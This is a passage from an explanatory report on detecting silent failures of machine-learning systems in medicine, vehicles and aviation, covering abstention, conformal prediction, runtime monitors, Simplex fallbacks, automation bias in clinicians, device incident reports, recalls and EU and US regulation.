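Later results are mixed. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report a detector of confident errors that matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 tests under distribution shift. But they tested it on general photographs, and Gutbrod's team found that the best methods for photographs often did poorly on medical images. Beating softmax is also a low standard where softmax performs close to chance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, found that withholding the least confident 10% of answers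 stopped helping as image quality got worse, and that it lowered accuracy for the most overconfident models.

The largest recent medical test is *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026). The researchers trained two models on NIH X-rays and examined 303,768 decisions by each, at the NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Confidence separated correct flags from false ones with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.69, but keeping the more confident half of one model's flags in Hanoi still reduced the share of false flags from 57% to 42%.

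Combining saliency maps with confidence never raised the AUROC for error detection by more than about 0.01. For one model, maps concentrated on the chest slightly more often for wrong flags than for correct ones at the NIH, but the reverse was true in Hanoi, so a rule fitted at the NIH made error detection worse in Hanoi.

The team also tried a consistency check, which measures whether a model gives the same answer for slightly altered copies of an image. At Stanford, the check had an AUROC of 0.62 for one model, about as good as using the model's confidence. The check is unlikely to expose a shortcut that remains in every copy. For example, a model that relies on a chest drain will probably give the same wrong answer each time.

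Abstention also withholds correct answers. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, added one monitor for unfamiliar inputs and another for low confidence to a model that detects network intrusions. The error rate fell from 12.33% to 2.25%, but the system withheld 24.45% of its answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the results would be:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
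| Given | 733 | 22 | 755 |
| Withheld | 144 | 101 | 245 |
| Total | 877 | 123 | 1,000 |

More than half of the withheld answers were correct. The results were much better on data about leaks in a control system, where one monitor cut errors from 12.57% to 0.13% and over 99% of the answers it withheld were wrong.

When a model abstains, someone still has to handle the case. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than they did with no model.

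### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. Developers choose an acceptable error rate, α, and collect n calibration cases with known answers. They score each case as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, so a high score means the model gave that answer a low probability. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a threshold.

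With 99 cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.70, the set C(X) for a new case X contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. If Y is the correct answer, the guarantee is

P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The proof requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. It has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct answer. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the sets will often be too large to be useful.

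A hospital can use the sets to decide what to do with each patient.

| Probability of illness | Plausible answers | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Not ill | Release without review |
| 45% | Ill or not ill | Refer to a doctor |
| 85% | Ill | Flag as urgent |

Distribution shift can break the guarantee. Suppose a new scanner leads the model to give the correct answer a probability below 0.30 in a quarter of cases. The sets will then contain the correct answer only 75% of the time, and the hospital will get no warning from the calculation.

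The guarantee also holds only on average across patients, so the errors can fall mostly on those who are ill. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, showed this with 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. They adjusted a model's predictions for the group's death rate and set α to 0.1. The sets contained the true outcome for 91% of all patients but only 61% of those who died. The system would have released the other 39% of those who died without review.

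This did not violate the guarantee, which allows the system to be wrong about 10% of all patients. If 22.8% of patients die, all the errors could be about those patients, and the sets would then be right for only 56% of them. Li's team also tried separate thresholds for patients who died and those who survived. Only 1.7% of the patients who died were then released without review, but 96% of all patients needed review. This was partly because there were few deaths, and a separate threshold at this error rate needs at least nine. The study is too small to show how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

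A conformal guarantee may also fail to cover the error that matters most, a missed failure. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an alarm for robots whose guarantee limits false alarms during successful runs in familiar conditions, but does not ensure that the alarm will detect a failure.

### The FAME test

Some monitors check a model's outputs against a written rule instead of estimating confidence. Yang and Wang (2025) tested one such system, FAME, on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator in *Taming Silent Failures*. The rule covered anything the detector classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead of the car. While the object stayed in that area, the detector had to give it a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

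The researchers ran 100 normal scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed silently in 31 of the difficult runs, and FAME caught 29 of those failures, or 93.5%. With so few failures, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 79% and 99%. In one run, glare hid a pedestrian from the detector for 12 frames, and FAME raised an alarm because someone it had been tracking nearby had disappeared.

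FAME raised no false alarms in the 100 normal runs, so the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends up to 3.6% per run. At 3.6%, a car that met ten such situations a day would have a false alarm about every three days. The paper gives no false-alarm count for the difficult runs, where false alarms seem more likely.

The high detection rate is less impressive because Yang and Wang defined a failure as a violation of the same rule that FAME checks. In the two failures FAME missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rule did not forbid. The rule also seems unlikely to catch cases where the detector misses a pedestrian entirely.

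The test covered one simulator, one detector and one type of rule, and Yang and Wang do not claim that the result applies more widely. It measured whether FAME raised an alarm, not whether a car could then avoid a collision. The result is good evidence that a simple monitor can enforce a precise rule, but weak evidence that such a monitor would catch 93.5% of dangerous errors on real roads.

### Handing control to a simpler system

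In the Simplex design, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, a learned controller normally operates the vehicle or machine. A monitor watches the physical situation and can switch to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup does not have to do everything the learned controller can. For example, a car's backup might only be able to brake.

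The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent an accident. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It has not crashed yet, but no controller can save it. For a car approaching an obstacle at speed v, the latest safe switching distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where t is the delay before braking starts and a is the braking deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 7 metres per second squared, d is 33 metres. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, it is 54 metres. A monitor that assumes a dry road would switch 21 metres too late.

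The US Air Force's Auto GCAS, a system of this kind, predicts when an F-16 is about to hit the ground, then rolls the aircraft level and pulls it up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 and fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13.

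Auto GCAS backs up a human pilot, not a learned model, but the same principle applies because the monitor can work regardless of why the main controller is making a mistake. Its way of locating the danger is harder to copy. The ground does not move, whereas a car's monitor may depend on a learned detector to find pedestrians. If that detector misses someone, the monitor will not trigger the brakes. Simplex therefore protects better against bad steering or planning than against bad perception, unless the monitor has its own sensors.

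The monitor must also decide when to return control to the learned controller. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built versions of the architecture for a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and found that the backup helped prevent faults caused by the learned controller. They warn that switching back and forth can make a machine unstable. Some designs therefore keep the backup in control until the machine meets a separate condition for returning control.

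### Redundancy and shared errors

Engineers can also run two models and act when they disagree. If each fails with probability p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

For models that each fail once in 1,000 cases, p is 0.001.

| Correlation | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 10,000 |
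| 1 (always fail together) | 1 in 1,000 |

If two models each fail 0.1% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 between their failures makes joint failures about 100 times as common as they would be if the failures were independent. When one model fails, the other fails about 10% of the time instead of 0.1%. Models can share errors because they were trained on the same data, rely on the same shortcut or take input from the same dirty camera. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear power, where the main concern about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs.

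Different designs do not guarantee independent errors, and independence is hard to check. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need about three million test cases without a joint failure to show that joint failures occur in fewer than one in a million cases.

Disagreement between two models also does not show which one is right. A car could brake whenever either model detects a pedestrian, and would then miss only the pedestrians that both models miss. But it would also brake for either model's false alarms. If each model has one false alarm in 1,000 cases and the false alarms are independent, the car would brake unnecessarily in almost two of every 1,000 cases.

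### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping in response to an alarm isn't always safe. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car can stop, but an ordinary aeroplane must keep flying and might circle in a safe area instead. Medical equipment can have the same problem, since a ventilator that shuts down may kill the patient.

A stopped car can also endanger people. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that the US regulator has pressed developers to keep their cars out of the way of emergency services. Texas is introducing requirements for licences and emergency response plans after similar incidents, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

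Whether a car should stop when an alarm goes off depends partly on what share of alarms are real. Suppose stopping in a freeway lane causes a crash 1 time in 1,000, and ignoring a real failure causes a crash 1 time in 10. Stopping is then safer if more than 1% of alarms are real. If stopping causes a crash 1 time in 100, that threshold rises to 10%. A car could reduce the risk of stopping by slowing down and leaving the road first, if the parts it needs to do so still work.

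Handing control to a driver takes time. At 65 mph a car travels about 29 metres a second, so if the driver needs five seconds to understand the situation, the car covers about 145 metres in that time. Remote workers can answer some questions, as Waymo's do, but they also need time and a clear view.

### Monitoring drift when outcomes are late or missing

A model can also get worse gradually, without any single input looking strange. The most direct check is to compare its predictions with what happened. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and found that true outcomes are often unavailable while a model is in use. In those cases, engineers monitor changes in the model's inputs and outputs instead.

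Suppose a model normally flags 10% of patients, but one week it flags 14% of 1,000 patients. Chance alone would usually move the figure by about one percentage point, so a monitor would raise an alarm. The hospital would then have to find out whether more patients were ill, a scanner had changed or the model was making more mistakes. A monitor can also miss a decline in accuracy when the relationship between symptoms and disease changes, which engineers call concept drift, because the model's inputs and outputs may look the same as before.

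Chapagai and colleagues show why a detected shift is a poor guide to accuracy. One model's average AUROC rose from 0.83 at the NIH to 0.89 in Hanoi, perhaps because the Hanoi labels were more reliable. At Stanford its average AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.82, but its sensitivity to fluid in the lungs dropped from 42% to under 1%. It still ranked those patients well, but the NIH threshold was far too high for Stanford. A monitor that counted the model's flags for each condition could have revealed the problem, because about one in six of the Stanford X-rays showed fluid.

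If doctors can determine the right answer from the image, a hospital can ask them to check a random sample of the model's results each week, but the sample will contain few rare cases. If a model predicts death within two years, the hospital can't fully check today's predictions until two years have passed. It could track deaths within three months instead, but a model that predicts early deaths well may predict later ones badly.

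## Human supervision, incident reports and regulation

Many monitors for learned models ultimately hand the case to a person. That person can make a mistake, as Waymo's remote worker did about the school bus. Working with a model can also make people worse at checking it. A doctor may accept a wrong answer because the software gave it (automation bias), and a nurse who has seen many false alarms may ignore a correct one (alert fatigue). A doctor who has used the software for years may also lose the skill needed to check it.

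Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, raising an alert threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more ill patients without an alert, and staff who rely on alerts may overlook those patients.

### Automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. The best-known medical experiment is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The product did not exist, and the researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. They made the first ten correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

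| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Clinical software makes far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and no patient's care depended on these readings. The study therefore shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so in hospitals. The effect may not be specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, doctors did about equally badly whether the same wrong advice was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert.

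A missing prompt can also mislead people. In a 2026 eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it comes closest to showing how a model's failure to flag something can lead a person to miss it too.

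Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on the limits of language models and how to evaluate their answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

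Doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The statistically adjusted gap was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial did not test whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

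Warnings about particular answers may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 trained doctors and a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

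The trial doesn't show which of the two warnings helped. Researchers had also inserted the errors, and other models may detect those more easily than genuine mistakes. If all the models learned the same falsehood from similar training data, the traffic light could be green for a wrong answer.

### Trials in which AI helped

The largest trial that Sánchez reviews, MASAI in Sweden, found that AI improved radiologists' results. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

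| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Chance could explain the difference in cancers that appeared between screenings, but there was no sign that the AI caused more women to have cancers missed at screening. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

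The results of MASAI and the eye-tracking study are compatible. Suppose the AI misses 10 of 100 cancers. At the rates in the eye-tracking study, readers would find about seven of those ten without the AI but only four with it. Screening would still improve overall if the AI helped readers find more than three extra cancers among the other 90. A hospital that tracked only the total would see this improvement but miss the fact that three patients had cancers its radiologists would have found without the AI.

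Evidence that a person and a model together do better than either alone is harder to find. MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone. In a 2024 trial, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

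Results from simulated consultations are more encouraging. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients and could submit up to three diagnoses each time. Their lists included the right diagnosis 62.3% of the time without an AI assistant and 74.6% of the time with it. The comparison favours the assistant, because doctors working without it could not look anything up. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the assistant.

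When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its mistake in 55.8% of cases if they could see its suggestions and 38.8% if they could not. The difference could be due to chance, but the 38.8% is itself a problem because it means doctors often made the assistant's mistake without seeing its suggestions. The study deliberately used difficult cases, which probably made shared mistakes more common. Even so, doctors who find the same cases hard as the assistant does are not an independent check on it.

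### Alert fatigue

Automation bias makes people accept a model's wrong outputs, but frequent false alerts also lead them to ignore correct ones, which is called alert fatigue. At Tufts, the sepsis model gave 24 false alerts for every true one, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right 96% of the time.

A model's accuracy figures do not account for alerts that staff ignore. If a model flags 62% of patients with sepsis but staff act on only half of those alerts, the hospital acts on 31% of cases. Comparing the model's scores with later diagnoses would still give a figure of 62%.

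Hospitals can measure alert fatigue by counting how often staff override the model, but Sánchez warns that the number is hard to interpret. A high override rate could mean that staff are tired of alerts or that they are correctly rejecting bad ones, while a rate near zero could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking it. To distinguish between these explanations, a hospital has to find out what happened to the patients whose alerts staff overrode.

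Companies also use learned models to filter out false alarms, but if a model filters out a real one, the doctor who should review it may never see it. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, an investigation published in February 2026, describes Medtronic heart monitors that are implanted under the skin. Medtronic says its AI greatly reduces false alerts while keeping true ones, but warns in its product literature that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms. The FDA has received at least 16 reports that these monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event and that no patient was harmed. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data.

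### Loss of skill

The main evidence that people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. They examined only procedures done without the AI. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

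The patients may have differed between the two periods, and three months is too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts. Sánchez's search found no other study that measured the effect directly.

If the loss is real, the doctors would have trouble noticing it. On average, each found adenomas in about 12 of 42 patients before the AI was introduced and 8 of 34 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, a hospital would need about 820 unassisted procedures in each period.

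Results from procedures done with AI would also hide doctors' loss of skill. In a separate trial of 685 patients, AI support raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital's results might therefore improve while its doctors became worse at finding what the AI misses. Sánchez proposes regularly testing doctors without AI, though nobody yet knows how often they should be tested.

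### The TruDi reports

When a human check fails, the first sign of a problem may be a report to a regulator. The case Reuters investigated in most detail concerns TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi would use machine learning.

TruDi had been on sale for about three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the change, it has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage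 to a major artery.

These reports are unconfirmed and do not establish that TruDi or its machine learning caused any injury. The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail and that it sometimes receives several about one incident. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi in operations where something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to the alleged injuries. Both stroke patients have sued, and Acclarent denies their allegations. One patient alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the claims in either suit.

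Reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in about four years). They do not include the number of operations, so greater use of TruDi could explain the increase. Publicity about injuries can also prompt more people to report. An investigator would need TruDi's logs from individual operations to compare the position it displayed with the instrument's actual position.

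Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. Of these, 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Many of the others may have nothing to do with the AI. But a surgeon who sees an instrument in the wrong place on a screen can't tell whether a sensor, a cable or a learned model caused the error, so some of these reports may involve a software fault they don't mention.

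### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a single report, because a company or regulator has decided that the product needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) searched FDA records for recalls of 950 devices and found 182, affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). A single fault could count more than once, because the researchers counted each device under each recall number.

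Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 recalls. Of all the recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate that earlier research found for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. An early recall can mean that the maker found a fault quickly, but it also means that the fault got through the review before sale.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, which Lee and colleagues suggest may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Another possibility is that these companies sell to more hospitals, so more people have a chance to notice a fault. The study did not adjust for how often hospitals used each device. It also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, some of which may have corrected errors.

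*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without one. The link was much less certain once the researchers adjusted for other differences between devices.

In the same study, researchers looked for the 43 recalled devices in the FDA's database of problem reports and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing about 22 of them. Some reports may have used a different name for the device, and some makers may have found the fault in their own tests. Still, a regulator that relied on these two sources would have had no warning about those 22 devices.

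### What incident collections leave out

In the preprint *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tried to measure how many AI failures are silent, using 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press. Bajaj classed an incident as silent if no monitoring alert went off and people discovered it through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. By that definition, 19 of the 36 (53%) were silent.

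Even a random sample of 36 incidents would only narrow the share of silent ones to between about 37% and 68%, and this sample was not random. Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of the evaluation system itself, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without them, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. A second expert labelled 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj on the type of each failure, but did not check which were silent. Most of the incidents involve language models, and the sources include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was conventional software. The result is reasonable evidence that silent failures are common among publicly known incidents, but not an estimate of how common they are in hospitals or cars.

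A larger collection also cannot measure how common silent failures are, because someone has to discover a failure before it can enter the collection. Suppose 200 failures set off an alarm and 800 do not. If all 200 become public but people discover only 40 of the 800, silent failures will make up 17% of the collection but 80% of all failures. A collection can also overstate the share of silent failures. Bajaj used court documents, and a failure that goes unnoticed for years may do enough damage to end up in court.

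Collections of incident reports also rarely include how many times a system was used. If one scanner has 20 reported errors in a million scans and another has 5 in 10,000, the second has 25 times the reported error rate but looks safer in a list of incidents. For cases such as TruDi, regulators would learn more from the number of operations performed with the system than from another hundred reports.

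### Reporting duties and laws

The law requires some failures to come to a regulator's attention, but most of the duties depend on someone noticing harm or danger first.

| Area | Main duty | Failures it could reveal | Failures it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Makers report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | A wrong output that someone connects to an injury | A missed illness that staff record as a late diagnosis |
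| US automated vehicles | Companies report crashes | An error that ends in a collision | A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone |
| European aviation | Crews, controllers and others report dangerous occurrences | Bad advice that leads to a near miss | Bad advice that the crew ignores or never recognises |
| EU high-risk AI | Providers will have to monitor their systems in use | None yet; later, a gradual loss of accuracy | Errors in cases where the provider never learns the right answer |

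Ren and colleagues explain that the FDA's database for US medical devices combines mandatory reports, such as those from manufacturers, with voluntary ones, such as those from health professionals. Mandatory reporting can reveal failures like those alleged for TruDi, where a patient is injured during an operation, but it is much less likely to reveal the cases that a sepsis model misses. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require studies on patients before clearance, or let a clearance expire unless the maker supplies further evidence.

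The FDA also has fewer people to look for faults. Reuters reports that a unit whose scientists tried to break devices' AI models lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in 2025 through layoffs and departures. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The US health department says the agency applies the same rigorous standards as before and is still recruiting.

The US has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and NHTSA learned of the child struck in Santa Monica through such a report in January 2026. Crash reports could not have revealed the pattern in Waymo's school-bus and closed-lane violations, because most involved no collision. Companies must also recall vehicles with safety defects even if no one has crashed, but the company or the regulator must first know about the defect.

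The National Academies committee notes that aircraft developers usually involve the Federal Aviation Administration early in development, while carmakers usually deal with NHTSA near the end. It wants regulators to rely less on investigating accidents and to require makers to show that a system is safe before the public uses it widely.

In European aviation, Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report occurrences that may pose a significant risk, even if nobody was hurt. These reports could reveal a learned model's error before a crash, provided that the crew recognised the danger. Rules specifically for AI in aviation were still a proposal in September 2026. The EU AI Act requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but does not apply them to aircraft directly.

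The AI Act's main obligations for other high-risk systems are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before the first were due to apply.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the uses the Act lists | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, including most AI medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

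The Council of the EU confirms both new dates, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists August 2028 as the date for the last of the Act's main stages. Until then, medical devices in the EU remain under the existing device law, which requires makers to publish safety notices when they correct a fault. Ren and colleagues included these notices in their search.

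Once they apply, the high-risk rules will require providers to monitor their systems after sale. This could expose failures that no individual user would notice, because a provider can compare thousands of outputs with what happened later. How much it exposes will depend on the specific monitoring requirements. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the 2026 amendment also revised these requirements.

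The rules will also require human oversight. Sánchez points out that a hospital could satisfy this requirement by having a doctor countersign each recommendation without examining it. Doctors could instead form their own opinion before seeing the model's answer, and record why they accepted or rejected it. Investigators could then see where the doctor and the model disagreed, and later find out which was right.
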